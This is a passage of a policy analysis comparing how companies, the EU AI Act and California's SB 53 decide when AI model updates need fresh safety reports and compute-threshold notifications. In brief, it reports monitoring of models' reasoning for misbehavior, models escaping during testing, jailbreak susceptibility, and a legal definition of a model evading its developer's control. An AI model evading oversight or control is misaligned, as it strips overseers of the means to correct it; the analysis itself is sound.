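By this reasoning, a company can clear an update in two ways. It can show that the update is weaker than a model it has already judged safe without special safeguards, or it can show that the update is about as capable as a model that has safeguards and give it similar ones. The second argument is strong when the company already assumes the model is dangerous, for example in biology, and has protected it accordingly, because another month of tests to prove the danger would change little.

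The Forum acknowledges, however, that benchmarks can miss important changes. A model that gains a new kind of ability, such as extended reasoning or operating a computer, may need separate tests even if its scores on the usual benchmarks have not improved.

### What OpenAI repeats and what it carries over

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no multiplier for updates. As the GPT-4.1 case showed, it covers an incremental update if the model has become unexpectedly and significantly more capable, measured against whatever OpenAI's existing reports already address. OpenAI has documented some updates in a full system card and others in an addendum, a short supplement to an earlier card. It published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and, less than four months later, a full card for another update, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). "High" in the table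 is the lower of the framework's two danger levels.

| Area | GPT-5.1 addendum | GPT-5.4 Thinking card |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Tests rerun, including recent ones on mental health and emotional reliance | Tests rerun, plus simulated long conversations and a sample based on real traffic |
| Jailbreaks | Test rerun | Test replaced with a harder one |
| Harmful requests with images | Tests rerun | Tests rerun |
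| Biological and chemical weapons | High rating and safeguards carried over from GPT-5 | High rating carried over from GPT-5.2 Thinking, with the safeguards described for GPT-5 |
| Cyberattacks | No plausible chance of reaching High | Treated as High, like GPT-5.3-Codex |
| AI self-improvement | No plausible chance of reaching High | No plausible chance of reaching High |

Repeating the tests was worthwhile because it showed that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and worse on self-harm prompts that included images. Readers would not have learned this from an addendum that only referred them to the GPT-5 card.

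The addendum has only one paragraph on the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI tested nearly finished versions of GPT-5.1 for cyberattack and self-improvement abilities but published only its conclusion, without scores, so readers can't tell how close the models came to the High level. OpenAI carried over the High rating for biology, which was cautious, but the addendum gives no results on whether GPT-5.1 had moved toward the framework's upper danger level. The safeguards for High were not meant to show whether it had.

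A result carried over from an earlier model can go out of date within a few releases, as the cyberattack row shows. In November 2025 OpenAI saw no plausible chance that GPT-5.1 would reach High, but by early March 2026 it was treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as High. OpenAI noticed the change because it kept testing, so this is not evidence that light documents let a dangerous model through.

### Small steps add up

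The argument that a new model is safe because it is similar to the last one gets weaker each time a company reuses it. Declines in safety that are too small to detect between one model and the next can add up over several releases, so a third model may be noticeably less safe than the first even if it is about as safe as the second.

Whether an update looks safer can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant on every content test, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance.

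The GPT-5.4 Thinking card has a similar case. OpenAI measured how well one AI model could detect another's misbehavior by reading its reasoning. Misbehavior was slightly easier to detect in GPT-5.4 Thinking than in GPT-5.2 Thinking, but somewhat harder than in GPT-5 Thinking. After examining individual examples, OpenAI attributed much of the decline from GPT-5 Thinking to flaws in two of the tests, which it plans to leave out of future cards until it has fixed them. That explanation may well be right, but if the card had compared GPT-5.4 Thinking only with the model just before it, readers would have seen only a small improvement.

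Readers cannot easily make these longer comparisons from old cards. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch. It also replaces tests that have become too easy. When it replaced the jailbreak test, it also ran the new one on GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and found a large improvement between those two and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Running new tests on a few old models takes far less work than fully assessing every update, and it directly addresses the worry about small steps.

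Another remedy is to compare every new model with the same older one. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each later frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A company can't avoid this rule by splitting a large improvement into small releases, because it always measures from the same model. Eventually, though, every new frontier model will clearly exceed the old one, and the rule will require a report for each, however minor the update.

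## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this category, so a company that thinks its model is not among the most advanced may have to convince a regulator. The duties fall on the model's "provider", the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based.

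The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

### Presumption, notification and rebuttal

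The legal test is a capability threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of that part of the Act, gives two grounds for classifying a model. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet the first ground.

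The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count, no matter how much compute its training took. The rules would therefore miss a narrow biology model, one of Hooker's examples of danger at low compute. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question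 of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before they start a large training run. If the estimate is too low to require notification, the provider must keep tracking compute, because later training can still push the model over the threshold.

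The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider argue, in the same notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The most natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, design and training data. The provider cannot cite safeguards as an argument, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end if it accepts it. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially.

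The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, and it takes into account how far a model is above the threshold. A rebuttal for a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore be easier in 2026 than in 2024. If GPT-4.1 had been subject to this procedure, OpenAI would have had to give the Commission evidence for its claim that the model was not frontier, and meet the duties in the meantime.

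### Models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a law firm's summary, lists some of the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the types of input and output. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions a model's reach and its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

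This power matters because the notification rule misses efficient models. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could match the best in the world and so meet the legal test. But as the Commission reads the rule, a provider must notify it only when a model crosses a compute threshold. Unless the provider reports the model voluntarily, the Commission has to find it itself.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet. No company is publicly known to have rebutted its classification, and the Commission is not publicly known to have designated a model below the threshold. Notifications are not public, so a dispute could have happened without outsiders knowing.

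### The documents that follow

The Act already requires a set of documents for general-purpose models, and classification adds to that set. The last two rows of the table come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

| Document | Which models | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | All general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | The AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and national authorities, on request |
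| Information for companies that build on the model | Same as above | Those companies |
| Summary of training content | All general-purpose models | The public |
| Notification with an estimate of training compute | Systemic-risk models | The Commission |
| Safety and Security Framework | Systemic-risk models under the Code | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Model Report | Systemic-risk models under the Code | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |

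All providers also need a copyright policy. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists extra duties for systemic-risk models, including assessing and reducing risks and reporting incidents.

The Safety and Security Framework corresponds to a company's own safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that it must also set out who in the company is responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risks and for providing assurance. The Model Report is the closest equivalent of a system card, but it goes to the regulator. Under the Code, a company has to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The only document that is always public covers training data, not safety tests. A company can therefore comply with EU law while releasing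 a model above 10^25 FLOP without a public safety report.

### What counts as training compute

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for the first large training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, but any compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters counts, and reinforcement learning changes them.

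If synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the provider has to count the compute that went into generating all of it, including the part it threw away. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

So far the model is below the threshold. But 300 billion of those tokens are synthetic, and the company selected them from 3 trillion that a larger model with 500 billion parameters had written. At two operations per parameter, generating those 3 trillion tokens took:

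2 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company has to notify the Commission. If only the selected tokens counted, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the company would not have to notify. Publishing all of the synthetic text would also keep the model below the threshold, because the compute used to generate publicly accessible data is exempt.

The compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller one's total, which favors distillation. A company could spend 10^26 FLOP training one model and use it to teach a much smaller one, whose total would include the compute used to generate its training text but none of the 10^26. Providers can also leave out failed experiments, the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and safety tests. The exemption for safety tests is sensible, since otherwise thorough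 testing could push a model over the threshold.

Providers can estimate the total from the model's design, as in this example, or from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilization

The Commission's examples assume 50% utilization and a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over 23 days.

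Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, in the provider's best judgment. A company could report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, turn out to have used 1.2 × 10^25, and still have made an acceptable estimate. An honest error can therefore determine whether a model close to the threshold is counted as above or below it.

### When an update is the same model

The EU decides whether a model is new by where it came from, whereas the fourfold rule that Anthropic once used depended on how much a model had improved. The European Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and that everything the same company later does to it is part of the same model. Several products with different names can therefore legally be one model, and an update that builds on the same run is not a new model even if it is far more capable. A model from a fresh run is new even if it is only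 slightly better.

A provider can't avoid its duties this way, because it has to keep the documentation current and assess the risks throughout the model's life, and the compute used for every update counts toward the model's total.

The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to say where a model ends, and says it takes a broad view of what a model is. If a company distills its own systemic-risk model, the smaller version may therefore legally count as the same model, even if its own compute is below 10^25 operations. The guidelines do not explain how this fits with the rule that excludes the larger model's training from the compute count.

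The broad view of what counts as one model can also delay when documentation is due. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2, 2025, and the Commission applies this deadline across a model's whole lifecycle. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out early enough to qualify for it. A much-improved version released in 2026 would also qualify if it came from the same pretraining run as a model already on the market in July 2025.

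### Updates under the Code of Practice

To keep its assessment current, a company that has signed the Code updates a Model Report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because more post-training or new tools have made the model materially more capable. If the company is making the change itself, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It also updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

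The requirements are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been through the Code's assessment process or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase that risk, and if the company knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that would foreseeably make it riskier. The company can then skip outside evaluators and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

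This is a stricter version of the companies' own argument for lighter documents, because it covers safeguards as well as capabilities. GPT-4.1 would probably have failed the comparison with GPT-4o because of its large gains in coding, but it might have passed a comparison with a stronger reasoning model. The main weakness is the exception that lets a company use an older model as the reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code.

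Providers that do not sign the Code have to show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission warns that they may get more requests for information, including about changes to their models, because it will know less about how they work.

### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

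Take an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is 10^25.

| Compute used for the modification | Share of the original | Does the modifier become the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% | No |
| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 37% | Yes |

In the second case, the modified model counts as a systemic-risk model because the original was one. The modifier has to notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models, although its technical documentation need only cover the modification. The Commission reasons that the original company could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks.

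The result changes if the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The modifier then uses a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as the cutoff, and both modifications in the table exceed it. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so this stricter fallback could apply often.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to count. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the larger modification in the table would cost nearly $8 million. Much smaller changes can be dangerous, such as fine-tuning a downloadable model to remove its safeguards. The one-third figure is only indicative, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that what counts as a significant change depends on the case. A small but dangerous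 modification could therefore still make someone a provider, though they would have little reason to expect that from the one-third figure.

The arithmetic also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a company takes another company's model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The resulting model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the modification used less than a third of the original compute, so under the rule of thumb the modifier is not a provider. The original model is below 10^25, so neither company has to notify the Commission. The guidelines do not address a chain of modifications by different companies, each below a third.

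### How many models the threshold will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how quickly the number would grow. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

They first projected the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. That figure is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, weighted by their own judgment. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

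The result depends heavily on how much of the year's training compute the largest model takes. If it takes half, there is room for at most two models of that size, compared with 20 if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning ran the forecast 1,000 times with shares between those values. The table gives the median result and, in parentheses, the range that contained 90% of the results.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
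|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column shows what would happen if the threshold moved with the largest training run. If the largest model so far had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, the rule would cover new models above 5 × 10^25. The number of new models covered would stay at about 15 a year, which would make a regulator's work easier to plan. A narrower rule, covering models within about a factor of three of the largest, would cover six to eight a year.

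As a check, Kumar and Manning ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its ranges. The method was fitted to data from those same years, so this is not the strong evidence they consider it to be. The 2024 result is a better test. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest 2024 model to match the database.

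The Commission's caseload could be higher or lower than these figures. They include models that companies release only outside the EU and some image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. They may also count separately several versions that the Commission would treat as one model. However, they leave out modified models for which the modifier becomes a provider, and Epoch AI's database does not contain every model.

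### Whether to raise the threshold

Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (July 2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and adding a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

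The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The changes that the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *EU AI Act News* (2026) mainly concern other parts of the Act, such as later deadlines for high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated on July 27, 2026, still has the 10^25 figure and marks no amendment.

The Act's wording supports raising the threshold. Systemic risk is supposed to be specific to the most advanced models, and Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 24 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2026, so a model just above 10^25 is far from the largest.

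The AI Office's capacity is another reason. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. With 77 models above the threshold, that would be about one safety specialist for every two models. The work would grow a little more slowly than the number of models, since one company's models can share a framework and many safeguards.

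The best reason for keeping the threshold is that a model does not become less dangerous when a better one comes out. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after it has dropped out of the top 20. New models trained with 10^25 FLOP also keep getting more capable. These reasons also count against a threshold that follows the largest training run. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the merits of such a threshold depend on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

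Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude about 53 of the 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2026. The Commission could still designate any of them, but it would have to find the risky ones and justify each decision. At present, providers have to come forward and show why their models should be exempt, which is a substantial advantage for a regulator with a small staff. The burden on a company whose model is plainly behind the frontier should be modest if the Commission handles rebuttals quickly.

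Kumar and Manning suggest either lightening the duties for less risky models while building the regulator's capacity, or narrowing the scope of the rules. The first option seems better suited to the EU. Much as Heim and Koessler proposed, the Commission could keep 10^25 operations as the threshold for notification and reserve the most demanding assessments for models near the frontier or with dangerous abilities. The Code already does part of this by treating similarly safe models more lightly, but only for companies with a suitable reference model.

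## California's line at 10^26 operations, and the New York and Illinois laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires safety documents for frontier models and took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable it is compared with other models. Unlike the EU, California has no procedure for exempting a model above its threshold or adding one below it.

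### Duties on the company and on each model

The text of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so a company can have duties before the model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

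| Duty | Who has it | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large frontier developers | The company |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The company |
| Report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | The company |
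| Publish a transparency report with basic facts | All frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |

The assessments cover only "catastrophic risk". Under SB 53 this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company could therefore leave out results such as GPT-5.1's scores on harassment and self-harm and still comply.

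SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for the assessments. A large developer chooses the promises in its own framework, which are then enforceable, and summarizes whatever assessments it did under that framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that a company could write a framework saying it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Such a framework would be legal, though it would embarrass the company.

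The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and publishes nothing breaks the law but doesn't risk that penalty.

### Compute from post-training

The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Take the earlier example of a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and suppose its developer spends another 10% of that on post-training:

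9.6 × 10^25 + 0.1 × (9.6 × 10^25) = 1.056 × 10^26 FLOP

The model became a frontier model when post-training passed 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4% of the first run.

A company may also release the model first and keep training it. The table follows one model through three small updates.

| Version | Compute added | Total | Transparency report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
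| First update | 3 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Second update | 2 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Third update | 2 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^26 | Only if it is a substantial modification |

No earlier version was a frontier model, so the second update counts as new and needs a report, even if it barely changes the model. The third update uses just as much compute but may not need a report.

SB 53 gives less guidance on counting compute than the EU's guidelines do. It has no margin of error like the EU's 30%, and it does not mention distillation or compute used to generate synthetic data. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warned that a company could train a large model, distill it into a small one with similar abilities, and release only the small one without a report. He suggested adding the large model's compute to the small one's total, but admitted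 that outsiders would struggle to trace it.

### What counts as deployment

The transparency report is due by the time a company deploys the model. Deploying means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model or combine it with other software, except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation.

A company that released a frontier model as experimental today, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could try to use this exception by arguing that the public was helping it evaluate the model. That argument would be weak if the company offered the model free to everyone and advertised it as its best, but much stronger for a preview limited to a few business customers who send back comments. SB 53 doesn't limit the length of such a preview or the number of testers, so a company could give many outsiders access for months before publishing anything, as long as evaluation remained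 the main purpose.

Internal use does not count as deployment, so a company can have its whole staff working with a frontier model without having to publish a report on it. A large developer must cover internal use in its framework and send summaries of any risk assessments to the state, but those summaries are confidential.

### "Substantially modified"

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. The state does not appear to have issued guidance on the term.

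Each large developer therefore sets its own threshold for when a changed model needs a new report. That threshold has some force, because a company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty under SB 53. If Anthropic still had its fourfold rule and used it for this purpose, an update with three times the effective compute of the last reported model would not need a report. A company can also change its rule if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General might still argue in court that a change was substantial in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever the framework said, and the law's text does not rule this out.

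Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report on substantially modified models, but they do not have to publish a framework. They have no legal definition of "substantially modified" and no published rule of their own for deciding which models qualify.

### When another company modifies the model

*More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post from before the bill passed, asked "modified by whom?" Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it, often without its developer's knowledge. The post warned that the original developer might have to report on a stranger's version, and proposed a sentence to exclude this. The legislature did not add one. But the duty to report arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and here someone else deploys it, so the better reading is that the original developer does not have to report, although the law could have made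 this explicit.

It is less clear whether the company that makes the change owes a report. This depends on whether the original developer's compute counts toward the second company's total. The table shows two cases.

| Original model | Second company's training | Second company covered if all compute counts | Second company covered if only its own counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | Yes | No |
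| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |

Curl thinks the law seems to count the computing power used in the original training run as well as the fine-tuning, since the definition of a frontier model includes the original run. He points out that Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a Qwen model were above the threshold, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. *More on SB 53* reached the opposite conclusion, based on the definition of a frontier developer, which refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A reader commenting on the post made much the same argument as Curl.

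The wording about "the person" favors counting only the second company's compute. But then neither company in the second row is a frontier developer, even though the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the EU's one-third rule, the second company would be responsible, because it added 37.5% of the original compute. Counting all the compute would make the second company a frontier developer, but it also leads to the odd result in the first row, where a company that added less than a thousandth of the original compute might need a complete safety framework. Curl proposes, as a compromise, counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

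### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set separate thresholds for fine-tuning. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A model trained from scratch needed more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach that cost.

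SB 1047 would have required much more than documentation. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and the bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

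Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025, a bill mainly about transparency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from July, describes a draft that was broader than the final law. A company that trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations became a "large developer" and had to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it deployed, including those below the threshold. The committee's amendments added a $100 million revenue test to spare small startups.

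The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the later cuts in its September analysis. The table compares the three versions.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Models covered | Those above the compute and cost tests, and some fine-tuned versions | All foundation models of a company with one model above 10^26 | Only models above 10^26 |
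| Who could change the scope | A state agency, which could reset the compute figure from 2027 | The Attorney General, who could redefine "large developer" | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |

The July draft of SB 53 would have come closest to settling a case like GPT-4.1's. If OpenAI had trained any model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have owed a report on GPT-4.1 too, even if GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI could have excluded models without a material catastrophic risk in its safety protocol, but it would have had to publish how it did so. As enacted, SB 53 would require a report only if GPT-4.1 itself took more than 10^26 operations to train.

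The committee said the September changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. In its findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is a reason for a revenue test, but not for letting a company with billions in revenue leave its smaller models undocumented. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, although SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers.

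*More on SB 53* criticizes the revenue test, noting that a model is no safer for having been trained by a lean startup. The test also counts revenue from every part of a business, so it could cover a bank or retailer that trained its own frontier model, though few would, because licensing a model is much cheaper. A more realistic problem is a startup with billions from investors and few customers, which could train one of the world's largest models and have to publish only basic facts about it. Even if the startup's revenue passed $500 million in March, it would not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

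### The Department of Technology's review

The Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not list "substantially modified" or "deploy" among the terms to review. The department can recommend a definition based on something other than compute or revenue, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had urged, but only the legislature can adopt it. Curl's article incorrectly describes the department as able to update the definition itself.

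According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a web page about the review, the department must consider several things:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it;
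- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify who and what it covers.

These criteria conflict. Training compute is easy to predict but hard for outsiders to check, while the reverse is true of capabilities. Revenue does well on most of the criteria, especially for companies that publish accounts, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. California's official schedule of reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August, and the department does not appear to have published a recommendation since. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still listed which companies to cover as one of California's open design choices.

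SB 53 requires the department to align its recommended definitions with any in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of the California law.

### Which models are above the threshold

Analysts disagreed from the start about whether SB 53 covered any existing models. *What is California’s AI safety law?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Brookings, said that no current model met the threshold, which it placed "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cited outside estimates that a few models had already crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major companies to follow soon.

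The Brookings figure cannot be right. "Several orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least a hundred, but Epoch AI had already counted 24 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, at most a factor of ten below California's threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was seven models above 10^26 by the end of 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins were probably correct, although their claim also rests on estimates rather than company figures.

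Brookings also estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that no model met the threshold. A company is a large frontier developer only if it has trained, or started training, a frontier model, so revenue alone is not enough. Both statements could be true only if all of these companies were still training their first frontier model.

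The ordinary meaning of "frontier" adds to the confusion. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee cited DeepSeek's R1 as a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A month later, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models because training them took too little compute. They added that US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

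SB 53 does little to settle such disagreements. Unlike the EU, California does not require companies to notify it when a model crosses the threshold, and a transparency report does not have to state the model's training compute. When a model comes out without a report, neither the public nor, at first, the Attorney General can tell whether it was below the threshold or its developer broke the law.

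Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be less likely to expose violations involving compute than other violations, because SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who know how long a training run lasted may not be among them. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

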